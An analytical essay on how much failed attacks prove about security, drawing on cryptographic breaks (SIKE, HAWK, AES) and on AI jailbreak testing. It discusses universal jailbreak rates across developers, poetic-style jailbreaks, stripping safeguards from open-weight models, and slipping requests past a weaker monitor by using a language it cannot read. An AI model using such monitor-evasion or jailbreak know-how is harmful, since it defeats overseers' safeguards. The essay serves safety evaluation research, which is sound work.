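The attack did not take years of work. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, Decru got the idea from a failed attempt to build on SIDH, and he and Castryck needed only a day or two after they came across Kani's theorem. Soon after, in August, a separate team (Maino and Martindale, 2022) published a slower attack that didn't depend on the special starting curve. The second attack is only weak evidence that the idea was easy to find, because the two groups had clearly been talking, as Galbraith says in the interview.

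### What a careful observer could have known in 2021

Costello's measure left out a group of attacks he knew about. The mathematician Christophe Petit had shown that the auxiliary points can reveal the secret when one person's walk is much longer than the other's, and later papers had extended his attack to more cases. SIKE's two walks were about equally long, and none of these attacks beat the general one there, so Costello counted them as useful warnings about other designs. He also cited a paper by Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny. They had tried several approaches and thought it extremely unlikely that Petit's attack could apply to SIKE, though Martindale later co-wrote the second successful attack on it.

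The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had objected in April 2021 that the recent advances had "killed a huge part of the SIKE parameter space". After the break, Bernstein (2022) explained the objection with an example from factoring. An algorithm by John Pollard works only when one of a number's prime factors has a rare property, and almost no large RSA key has such a factor. By Costello's measure, the algorithm was no progress. But it inspired Hendrik Lenstra's elliptic-curve method, which works on numbers in general and now speeds up part of the number field sieve. Attacks on special cases often lead to general ones, so someone who counts only attacks on the recommended settings will miss the early warnings.

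This criticism was fair, and it carries more weight because Bernstein first made it before the break. But progress on special cases doesn't always spread. Costello's own list includes a 1990s attack that broke ordinary elliptic-curve cryptography for one special, clearly defined family of curves, and well-chosen curves have withstood it for about 30 years. With SIKE, the attacks kept extending to more cases, and they used information that every user of the scheme had to publish.

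The general attack that Costello tracked doesn't use the auxiliary points, so the steady amount of computation it required was no evidence of how much those points revealed. Kutas (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, separates the older "pure" problem of finding an isogeny between two curves from the seemingly easier problem in which the attacker also has the points. SIKE relied on the second problem. The pure problem remains unbroken, as Castryck and Decru stressed to Heninger. SIKE's points turned out to reveal the secret isogeny completely, and *Breaking SIKE* (2023), a set of lecture slides, lists such points as one way to represent an isogeny.

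Isogenies had also attracted few attackers. In the talk *On the Security of Supersingular Isogeny Cryptosystems*, Galbraith (2016) said the schemes might be secure but that there was "lots of research still to be done". In the 2022 interview he says that too few people had studied isogenies, especially people who also understood quantum algorithms. This later remark is weaker evidence because he already knew about the break. He also admits that the break surprised him. He had worried about the auxiliary points, but he expected the attack to need a quantum computer.

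A simple calculation shows how little ten clean years can prove. With a flat prior for the yearly chance of a break, the probability of m more clean years after the first n is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Ten years without a break give a scheme a probability of 11/21, or 52%, of lasting another ten. Galbraith describes isogenies as a very active field only for the last five years or so. If only those five years count, the probability falls to 6/16, or 38%. This estimate is crude because it ignores everything else people knew about the scheme, but it shows roughly how much confidence "a decade unscathed", Costello's heading for this argument, can support.

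Nobody could have known in 2021 that SIKE would be broken the next year. I would still put the odds of a serious break within a couple of decades at no better than even, and that was enough reason not to rely on SIKE alone. It was a reasonable candidate for more study, or for use alongside an older scheme so that an attacker would have to break both. Costello himself promoted such combinations. NIST was similarly cautious. In July 2022, a few weeks before the break, it chose four other schemes as winners and kept SIKE for a further round.

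### What the prizes measured

In June 2021, Costello and his colleagues offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two small versions of SIKE, with primes of 182 and 217 bits. They chose the sizes so that a real advance would make both easy to break, while the known attacks would need a large but feasible amount of computing. Castryck and Decru's program later broke them in about four and six minutes.

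In Naor's terms these were good challenges, since they exposed the false assumption as soon as anyone had the right idea, but they did much less to produce that idea. Even the larger prize had an expected value of only $500 for a specialist who saw a 1% chance of finding a new attack. Someone could also have won by spending enough on computers, which would have confirmed the existing cost estimates without revealing any weakness. Naor lists this as a limitation of his approach.

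The prizes for McEliece's scheme show a different problem. The scheme hides a message by deliberately adding errors that only someone who knows the secret structure of the code can remove. The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, ran a contest in 2023 and 2024 to recover that structure from public keys of many sizes. It numbered the puzzles and paid $10,000 for any solution to TII-70 or above. The highest-numbered puzzle solved by the May 2024 deadline was TII-83.

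In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (August 2026), Saarinen reported solving TII-252 in 6 minutes 15 seconds on a 12-core laptop. He used an extension of a recent attack that he had discovered through experiments with AI.

If the labels measured real difficulty, TII-252 would have been 2^169 times as hard as TII-83. But they measure only the cost of blind guessing. The secret consists of a polynomial and a set of positions, and the label is the base-2 logarithm of

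(possible polynomials) × (possible sets of positions) × (steps to check one guess)

For TII-252 this comes to about 2^106.5 × 2^115.6 × 2^29.9, or 2^252. Saarinen's attack uses linear algebra to find the hidden structure, so the number of possible guesses has little effect on how long it takes. TII-129 took him four and a half hours on a larger machine, far longer than TII-252, so the labels don't rank the puzzles correctly by difficulty for this attack.

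The attack works on particular settings where the secret polynomial has a low degree, 11 for TII-252. Classic McEliece, the version that became an international standard in 2026, uses degrees of 64 and above. Saarinen describes his results as evidence, but not for Classic McEliece. He says most of the other new structural attacks would need more than 2^256 steps against it. One further paper conjectures a much faster attack, but he has found no convincing evidence for or against the conjecture.

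By Bernstein's argument, several attacks on special cases in one year are a reason to trust Classic McEliece somewhat less, even though none of them breaks it. It still deserves more trust than SIKE did in 2021, because cryptanalysts have studied McEliece's scheme since 1978 and have found and measured many partial attacks.

### Calendar years and years of work

Even factoring has received less research effort than its age suggests. Heninger argues that there is "little market for cryptanalysis", based on what she calls totally unscientific interviews with researchers. She estimates that factoring research receives at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while quantum computing receives something like a billion. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, $300,000 a year pays for three researchers, who do only 30 person-years of work in a decade.

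The work is also unattractive because it demands deep knowledge of both number theory and programming, and a student who spends years failing to improve on the number field sieve may have nothing to publish. Publishing is less of a problem in research on lattices, the basis of most of the new standards, because negative results count as contributions. But Heninger reports that designers are inventing new lattice assumptions faster than anyone can analyse them.

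Thomé suggests that a tidy assumption can discourage attacks, because people who build on it come to treat its hardness as settled. He and Antoine Joux, another specialist, believe that factoring is far easier than the number field sieve makes it look and that a much faster method exists, though nobody has published one. Both know the failed attacks well, but they don't take them as evidence that the problem is truly hard.

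In one case, more effort would probably have changed the record. In 2013, Thomé and three colleagues found a dramatically faster way to compute discrete logarithms in certain number systems. Thomé thinks better funding could have produced it five to ten years earlier. During those years, the problem's record of withstanding attack grew longer mainly because too few people were working on it. Castryck and Decru likewise told Heninger that SIKE could have been broken sooner if more mathematicians had looked at cryptography, since their attack follows from 1990s techniques.

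The published record also leaves out classified government research. Paul Kocher, a cryptographer whom Heninger interviewed, says that in classified work the attackers get most of the money and glory. A government that found a faster way to factor would have good reason to keep it secret.

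## When some systems are attacked far more than others

Cryptanalysts have spent decades on some problems and a few years on others, and people who test AI safeguards also divide their effort unevenly. The total number of attempts can hide this. Suppose that red teamers make 990 attempts to get harmful help from a model, with 900 on biological weapons and ten in each of nine other harm categories, such as fraud and hacking, and every attempt fails. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for biological weapons is about 0.3%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives a limit of about 26% for each of the other nine categories.

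Pooling all 990 attempts would also give a limit of 0.3%, but only for an attacker who chooses categories in the same proportions as the testers did. A fraudster makes every attempt in the fraud category, where the testers made ten. If one fraud attempt in five worked, there would still be about an 11% chance that all ten of the testers' attempts failed.

The 90 attempts in the nine lightly tested categories provide a little more evidence when taken together. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time in all nine, the chance of 90 straight failures would be about 1%, so attacks probably don't succeed that often in every category. But they could succeed much more often in one category, and an attacker could exploit that category alone.

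### Dividing a fixed budget

If all ten categories were equally harmful and attackers targeted the weakest, the testers should have made 99 attempts in each. The limit would then be about 3% in every category. The limit for biological weapons would be ten times higher than before, but the highest limit would fall from 26% to 3%.

Harms are rarely equal, though. Let h be the harm done by one successful attack in a category, and n the number of failed attempts there. After those failures, the expected harm per attempt could still be up to about h × 3/n. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will look for the category where that product is largest, so testers limit the worst case by making n proportional to h. The split of 900 to ten is therefore right if a successful biological attack is 90 times as harmful as a successful attack in any other category, and the ratio may be even higher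 for a pandemic compared with a phishing email.

That reasoning assumes attackers switch between categories, and most don't. Someone who wants to steal credit card numbers has no use for a pathogen. If each category has its own attackers, the total of h × 3/n over all the categories matters more than the largest single value. Adding one attempt to a category lowers its term by about 3h/n², so the total is smallest when h/n² is equal across categories, which makes n proportional to the square root of h. With harms in the ratio of 90 to one, biological weapons would get about 508 attempts, still half the budget, and each of the other categories would get about 54, five times as many as in the original split.

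Under both rules, attempts serve only to lower a limit. But testing also finds flaws that a developer can repair, and these are usually easiest to find in a neglected category. If the doubling rule from fuzzing held here, ten more attempts on fraud would reveal about as many new weaknesses as 900 more on biological weapons. This is a good reason to test every category briefly before concentrating on one.

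### HAWK and AES

Uneven scrutiny is hard to study because nobody knows how much effort earlier attackers spent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), however, describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to attack two targets with very different histories, spending about $100,000 in model use on each. One was HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. The other was AES, a standard since 2001 and one of the most studied ciphers in the world.

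A digital signature shows that a message came from its sender. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for signature schemes that would resist attack by a quantum computer. It uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its designers start with a very orderly lattice and disguise it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

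Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker who could find one efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, and discovering, programming and checking the attack took about 60 hours. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that the symmetry turns the search for a secret key into a series of lattice problems in about n/2 dimensions, where n is the number in the version's name. The work needed to solve them still grows exponentially with n.

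| Version | Estimated steps before | Estimated steps after | Fall in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 37% |

Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's effective key strength in half. That is roughly true of the size of the lattice problem but overstates the drop in the exponents. A single server can now recover a key in a few hours for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge. Attacking the two larger versions is still far from practical. Doubling the key sizes would restore the lost strength but remove the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement.

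AES lost much less. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview improved an existing attack on a seven-round version. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look each one up in a huge table. The model found a fingerprint that is the same whatever that quantity is, so the attack no longer has to try each value. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before.

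Nobody can run the attack on AES, because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. Its speed-up of 200 to 800 times lowers the exponent of the running time, written as a power of two, by eight to ten. The exponent for HAWK-512, a full-strength version, fell by 42. The AES attack also reaches only seven rounds, the same number as the work it builds on, so the security margin of AES, counted in rounds, has not changed.

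### How much of the difference scrutiny explains

The obvious explanation is that 25 years of attacks on AES had left few weaknesses to find, whereas HAWK was still new. The crude formula that gave SIKE even odds of another decade without a break is consistent with this. It puts the chance of a break in the next year at 25% after two years without one, and at about 4% after 25 years.

But HAWK and AES differ in structure as well as age. A public-key scheme needs mathematical structure so that the owner of the secret key can easily do what nobody else can. That structure also gives attackers something to exploit, which in HAWK's case was a symmetry. The designers of a cipher like AES don't need this structure, so they can mix the data in whatever messy way runs fast. HAWK might have lost more security than AES even if the same number of people had studied both.

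Anthropic's follow-up work allows a fairer comparison because it covers other ciphers. LEA is an international standard for small, low-power devices. The best previous attack published on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a cipher that lost to AES in NIST's competition in the 1990s. The earlier attack needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions.

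Cryptanalysts have studied LEA far less than AES, and the gain on it was enormous. This is better evidence for the scrutiny explanation than HAWK is, but it is still weak. The gains on Salsa20, SHA-1 and Poseidon were less than tenfold, even though Poseidon is much newer than AES. Researchers may also have had little reason to improve an attack on six rounds of Serpent, a 32-round cipher, so the old figure may have been easy to beat. Anthropic calls this work preliminary and is still finding out how many messages the LEA attack needs and why it works less well on some keys than others.

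Selective publication is another problem, because Anthropic reports the attacks that worked but lists no targets on which the model found nothing. If it attacked ten young schemes and succeeded only against HAWK, the result would reflect Anthropic's choice of example more than the security of young schemes. The company also says these are the strongest attacks it has found so far, so they are a poor guide to what $100,000 usually buys.

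HAWK also received some attention. Liu asked on NIST's behalf for more attempts to break the candidates in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (December 2025). HAWK was one of nine schemes that advanced in May, according to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). A reply to the announcement quotes NIST's view that HAWK's security assumptions were "relatively novel", and Saarinen says the status report behind the decision encouraged further analysis of them.

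By the end of June, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) had shown that HAWK as specified lacked some of the protections its designers had claimed beyond preventing forged signatures. Another team proposed a much faster attack on HAWK's keys, but it rested on a faulty assumption, which Saarinen found after about two days of work with AI models. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later in the same week as Anthropic. The 60 hours therefore leave out a great deal of other people's work, and HAWK would probably have been broken within months even without Mythos Preview.

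Scrutiny probably explains part of the difference between HAWK and AES, but with only one scheme of each kind, nobody can say how much. To test this properly, researchers would pick many targets in advance, spend the same amount on attacking each, and publish every result. CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic assembled with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, would make such a test easier.

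### When a reputation puts attackers off

In its first runs, the model that found the AES attack barely tried. It wrote in one message that there was "nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence." An Anthropic researcher replied that models tend not to attempt the task because they think it is impossible. The model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds of AES, and the researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven. Over the next few days, the model drifted to simple attacks and at one point leaned towards switching to a different cipher. The researcher sent three more messages telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. It found the key idea after about three days.

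Those first runs against AES had almost no chance of finding a weakness, because the attacker had assumed there was none to find. If someone had logged them as failed attacks, they would still have looked like evidence that the cipher is strong. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with HAWK, where one copy of the model dismissed the idea behind the attack as infeasible before a second copy made it work.

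People can do the same, as Thomé suggested about hardness assumptions that everyone treats as settled. AES probably suffers less from this than most targets, because a real break would make someone's career. An old, reputable but little-known cipher may attract few attacks because breaking it would bring little recognition, and Anthropic thinks that many ciphers in use today have had less scrutiny than they should. Bug bounties for AI models could easily have the same problem, since people who earn money only when they succeed will prefer to attack models that are easier to break.

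### Harm categories, developers and open models

The gaps between AI safeguards are as large as those between ciphers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at the UK AI Security Institute, compares how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak in different settings. For one model, it took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. For the latest models from different developers, it took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and each figure comes from a few cases, but a 30-fold difference within a single model is too large to attribute to luck alone.

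The UK AI Security Institute attributes these differences mostly to how much work a company puts into its defences. Some of the strongest defences are separate monitoring programs that look for only one kind of request, so they don't protect against other kinds. Categories with few harmless uses are also easier to block. A filter can refuse most questions about enhancing a virus without annoying many customers, whereas thousands of people ask about network security because they work in it. Protection can be patchy even within a category, and the institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

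A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Capability can even help the attacker. If a strong model understands a language or code that the weaker program monitoring it does not, the attacker can use it to communicate with the model without the monitor understanding them.

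Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to protect. Their users can switch off any monitoring program and easily remove the training that makes the model refuse, and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls. According to the summary of Davies' talk, they are 15 times easier to break than closed models. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this leading open model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a simple attack. A tester who only asked directly could have seen hundreds of refusals in a row and learned almost nothing about what an attacker could do.

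Testing can also be uneven across writing styles. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into poetic language. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) turns that idea into a standard test by rewriting harmful requests from an existing collection in a range of literary forms without changing what they ask for. Each dimension added to the testing leaves fewer attempts for each combination. Ten harm categories, five languages and three styles make 150 combinations, so 990 attempts average fewer than seven per combination. Even seven failed attempts in a row would leave an upper limit of about 35% on the attack success rate.

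Twenty-five years of attacks on AES showed how strong it already was but did not make it stronger. AI developers, however, repair their safeguards after a break, so heavy testing of one category can strengthen its safeguards as well as provide evidence of their strength. The neglected categories get neither benefit unless the developer extends the same defences to them.

### One set of attacks on several developers' models

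Most comparisons between developers rely on tests that different people ran in different ways. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a California research non-profit, instead used the same attacks on every developer it compared. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer chose the other 500 by hand.

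The test covered five domains with 72 harmful requests each. Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken more than two million trials, so the team worked in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. It tried the rest on 24 new requests, then ran those that remained on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests.

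The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hand-picked attacks produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set produced any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also estimated how much an attacker with the team's tools would pay, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
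|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Even the two weaker models withstood the attacks in biology, which fits the UK institute's finding that developers protect that category best. Someone who had tested only biology would have rated all four models equally.

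The biological results are less certain, however, because the automated judge missed 20 of the 60 successful biological attacks in a sample that people checked. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the judge also missed 27% of successful explosives attacks and still recorded universal jailbreaks there. It also recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the previous version of Grok. Grok's biological safeguards have therefore probably improved, but the judge may have missed a few universal jailbreaks.

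The $14,200 figure appears in all 12 cells without a success. The method divides by the number of successes, so the team substituted three for zero in those cells, as in the rule of three. The figure therefore reflects how much searching the team did and can't be used to rank those cells. It is also a lower limit on the average cost. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,420 would still have nearly a 10% chance of success. These estimates apply only to attackers who draw from the same pool, because the team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

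The agreement between the two sets of attacks may be the most useful result for dividing a budget. Grok and Gemini were each tested in five domains, and the random and hand-picked attacks ranked these ten combinations in almost the same order by average success rate (a rank correlation of 0.93). Cheap random attacks were therefore enough to show where the expert would do best, at least for models weak enough to be broken. A shared minimum standard could help governments use results like these, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that they direct limited testing budgets to the models and domains that need the most scrutiny.

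Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and co-wrote the study, says in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some developers have dealt with much of the problem and others have not. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker. But each jailbreak they counted got usable detail on at least three-quarters of a domain's requests, and differences in severity seem unlikely to explain a gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

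### Which results people hear about

A system's list of known flaws depends on both the system and how much attention it has received. Suppose two systems have 20 flaws each, and testers find 80% of the flaws in the first and 10% of those in the second. The first has 16 published flaws and four hidden ones, while the second has two published and 18 hidden. A buyer who counts published flaws will choose the second. Most of the bad news about HAWK came in the 11 weeks after NIST advanced it, probably more because of the new attention than because of any change in the scheme.

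Failed attacks mostly go unpublished, because few journals or newspapers want them, and their absence makes systems look weaker. Unreported breaks make systems look safer than they are. The Indian Express reports that some people hoard their jailbreaks so that companies won't close the loophole. Others would like to tell the company, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to do so, though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it. Nobody knows whether the unpublished failures or the unreported breaks matter more for a given system.

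Selective publication by a developer can make readers too confident in a safeguard. Suppose a company commissions three independent tests of a flawed safeguard, each with a detection power of 0.5, and publishes only one that found nothing. The chance that at least one of the three finds nothing is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, so the published test has an effective detection power of only 12.5%. A reader who began at 50% confidence in the safeguard and believed this was the only test would raise their confidence to 67%, when 53% would be right. Testers can prevent this by announcing each test before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is. FAR.AI partly does this by running the same attacks on every model and reporting the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

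Some results also take much longer to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see a secret key come out, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES attack was correct. Breaks that run on a real computer will therefore tend to appear first, and these are mostly attacks on weak or weakened targets. A subtle advance against a strong target may appear late or never, because nobody has time to check it.

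### Why success rates are hard to compare

Even published numbers from competent testers can mean quite different things. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of a program's random attacks produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 77% of the attacks an expert picked by hand, although the model, the requests and the judge were the same. It also follows that the 500 hand-picked attacks that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of strength than the 1,000 random ones, even though the rule of three would give the random ones a smaller upper bound on the success rate.

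Costs depend on definitions in the same way. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 as the price of a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak and screens out weak candidates first, and $954 without the screening. The change of definition also reverses the order of the domains. Hacking is Grok's cheapest domain by the first measure and the most expensive by the second, among the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. Timm and colleagues found that the models ranked the same under every setting they tried, so comparisons between developers are more reliable than any single price.

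Comparisons between separate studies are less reliable. Claude Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet the UK institute's experts found a jailbreak for single hacking questions in only a few hours. Both results can be true, since the experts could change their attacks as they went and did not have to reach a 75% success rate across a fixed list of requests.

A shared test solves much of the problem of uneven testing, but like any fixed set of attacks, it becomes easier to pass once developers can train on it. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks and plans to update the rest as new attacks appear.

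## New kinds of attacker and shared blind spots

Failed attacks are evidence of what those particular people and tools can do. The encryption scheme SIKE withstood a small circle of isogeny specialists for ten years, and an old flaw in FFmpeg went undetected through millions of runs by fuzzers that could not read the code. Attackers with different knowledge or tools then quickly found the weakness in SIKE and the flaw in FFmpeg.

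Testers can try to avoid such surprises by recruiting more attackers. This works well if the attackers overlook flaws for unrelated reasons, but badly if they have a shared blind spot, which is a cause that makes many attackers miss the same flaw. For example, none of them may have learned a certain technique, or they may all dismiss the same idea.

### How a shared blind spot limits confidence

Suppose that a safety measure has a flaw. With probability c, the flaw lies in a blind spot that all the attackers share, and none of them finds it. Otherwise, each attacker finds it with probability d, independently of the others. The probability that all n attackers miss it is

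c + (1 − c)(1 − d)^n

This replaces 1 − d, the chance that a single search misses a flaw, in the earlier Bayes formula. The table shows the resulting confidence that the measure is sound, for someone who starts at 50% and whose attackers each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw outside the blind spot.

| Attackers who failed | c = 0 | c = 5% | c = 20% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
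| 100 | 99% | 95% | 83% | 67% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 83% | 67% |

After ten failures, the blind spot makes little difference, because ten weak attackers could easily have missed an ordinary flaw too. After 100, it accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt. As n grows, the chance that every attacker misses an ordinary flaw, (1 − d)^n, shrinks towards zero, and the overall probability of a miss settles at c, the chance that a flaw lies in the blind spot. Someone who started at 50% confidence can therefore never get above 1/(1 + c), which is 83% when c is 20%.

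If there is a flaw and 100 such attackers have missed it, the chance that it lies in their blind spot is 0.2/0.205, or about 98%. The best attacker to add next is therefore someone unlike them. Suppose a newcomer has a 50% chance of finding any flaw, including one in the blind spot. If the newcomer also fails, confidence rises from 83% to 91%. If another hundred attackers of the old kind had failed instead, it would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point.

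The model is crude, since few flaws are completely invisible to a whole group. More often, some flaws are much harder than others for everyone to find, which has a similar effect. The bigger difficulty is that testers can't learn c from failed attacks, because a hundred failures look the same whether the measure is sound or has a flaw that is hidden from everyone. Evidence about c has to come from cases where somebody later found what the group had missed.

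### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. When a program has to be very reliable, they sometimes have several teams write separate versions, then run them all and accept the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a related method, with two separately written programs controlling its flaps. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a million runs.

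In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a small anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss their work with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

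Most of the programs, 23 in all, were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them, although the California program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. Four of the 27 programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but comparing cosines can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer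 in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another is that debugging removes individual slips and leaves the shared mistakes behind. The second explanation matters for AI safeguards because developers repair the flaws testers find. The longer the same sort of people test a safeguard, the more its remaining flaws tend to be ones that such people overlook.

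The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson also stress that having several versions can help, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently. After supporters of the method objected strongly, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some of these critics of misdescribing the work. The result is still good evidence that people who work separately may make the same mistakes. But it doesn't provide a value of c for a red team, because writing a program and attacking one are different tasks.

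Measuring c precisely may be impossible where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. To check that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs, an engineer would need about three billion runs without a joint failure, so the engineer might as well test the combined system directly.

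### Three old hypotheses

In 2026, some problems that people had worked on for decades met a new kind of attacker. Computer scientists rely on hypotheses about how much work certain problems require, much as cryptographers do. AI models refuted three of the best known in October:

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of three-part conditions, grows exponentially with n.
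- The 3SUM hypothesis held that no method can tell whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps.
- The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis held that no method can find the shortest routes between every two of n places in a network in substantially fewer than n³ steps.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes the second and third as half-century-old conjectures. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*.

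These results overturn the hypotheses but don't make the problems much easier. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², ignoring constant factors. The new 3-SAT method takes time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). For a million choices, that divides the exponent by about four, which still leaves far too much work for any computer.

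Decades of failed attempts may have been quite good evidence that no large improvement was easy to find, even though they were poor evidence that no improvement existed at all. So far, the improvements don't affect anyone who relied on 3SUM taking at least n^1.9 steps, but they remove the support for results that used the exact hypotheses to show that other problems are hard.

Experts had also disagreed about some of these questions. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist, had long been openly sceptical of the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has now been shown to be false as well. But expert doubts can also be wrong. Many theorists doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, but an OpenAI model proved it in October.

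### What a 9% success rate implies

That proof was one of about 370 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. According to Aaronson, the company had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, using roughly three hours of heavy computing on each. The model therefore solved about 9% of them, usually in one attempt. Whole communities had spent years on many of these problems.

So for at least 9% of the list, people had not found a solution that a different kind of solver could reach in an afternoon. This is a good reason to give less weight to how long a problem has been open. It is weaker evidence of blind spots, because the total doesn't show how hard people had tried. Some of the problems may have stayed open mainly because few mathematicians had spent a month on them.

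The 9% counts all solutions, including many that proved what experts expected, so it is not the chance that a given hardness assumption is false. One solution, for example, showed that programs with very little memory gain no extra power from random choices, which most theorists already believed. Only a solution that refutes a hardness claim counts as a break. If a tenth of the solutions had done so, the rate of breaks would have been about 0.9%, and even that would be an average over problems with very different histories.

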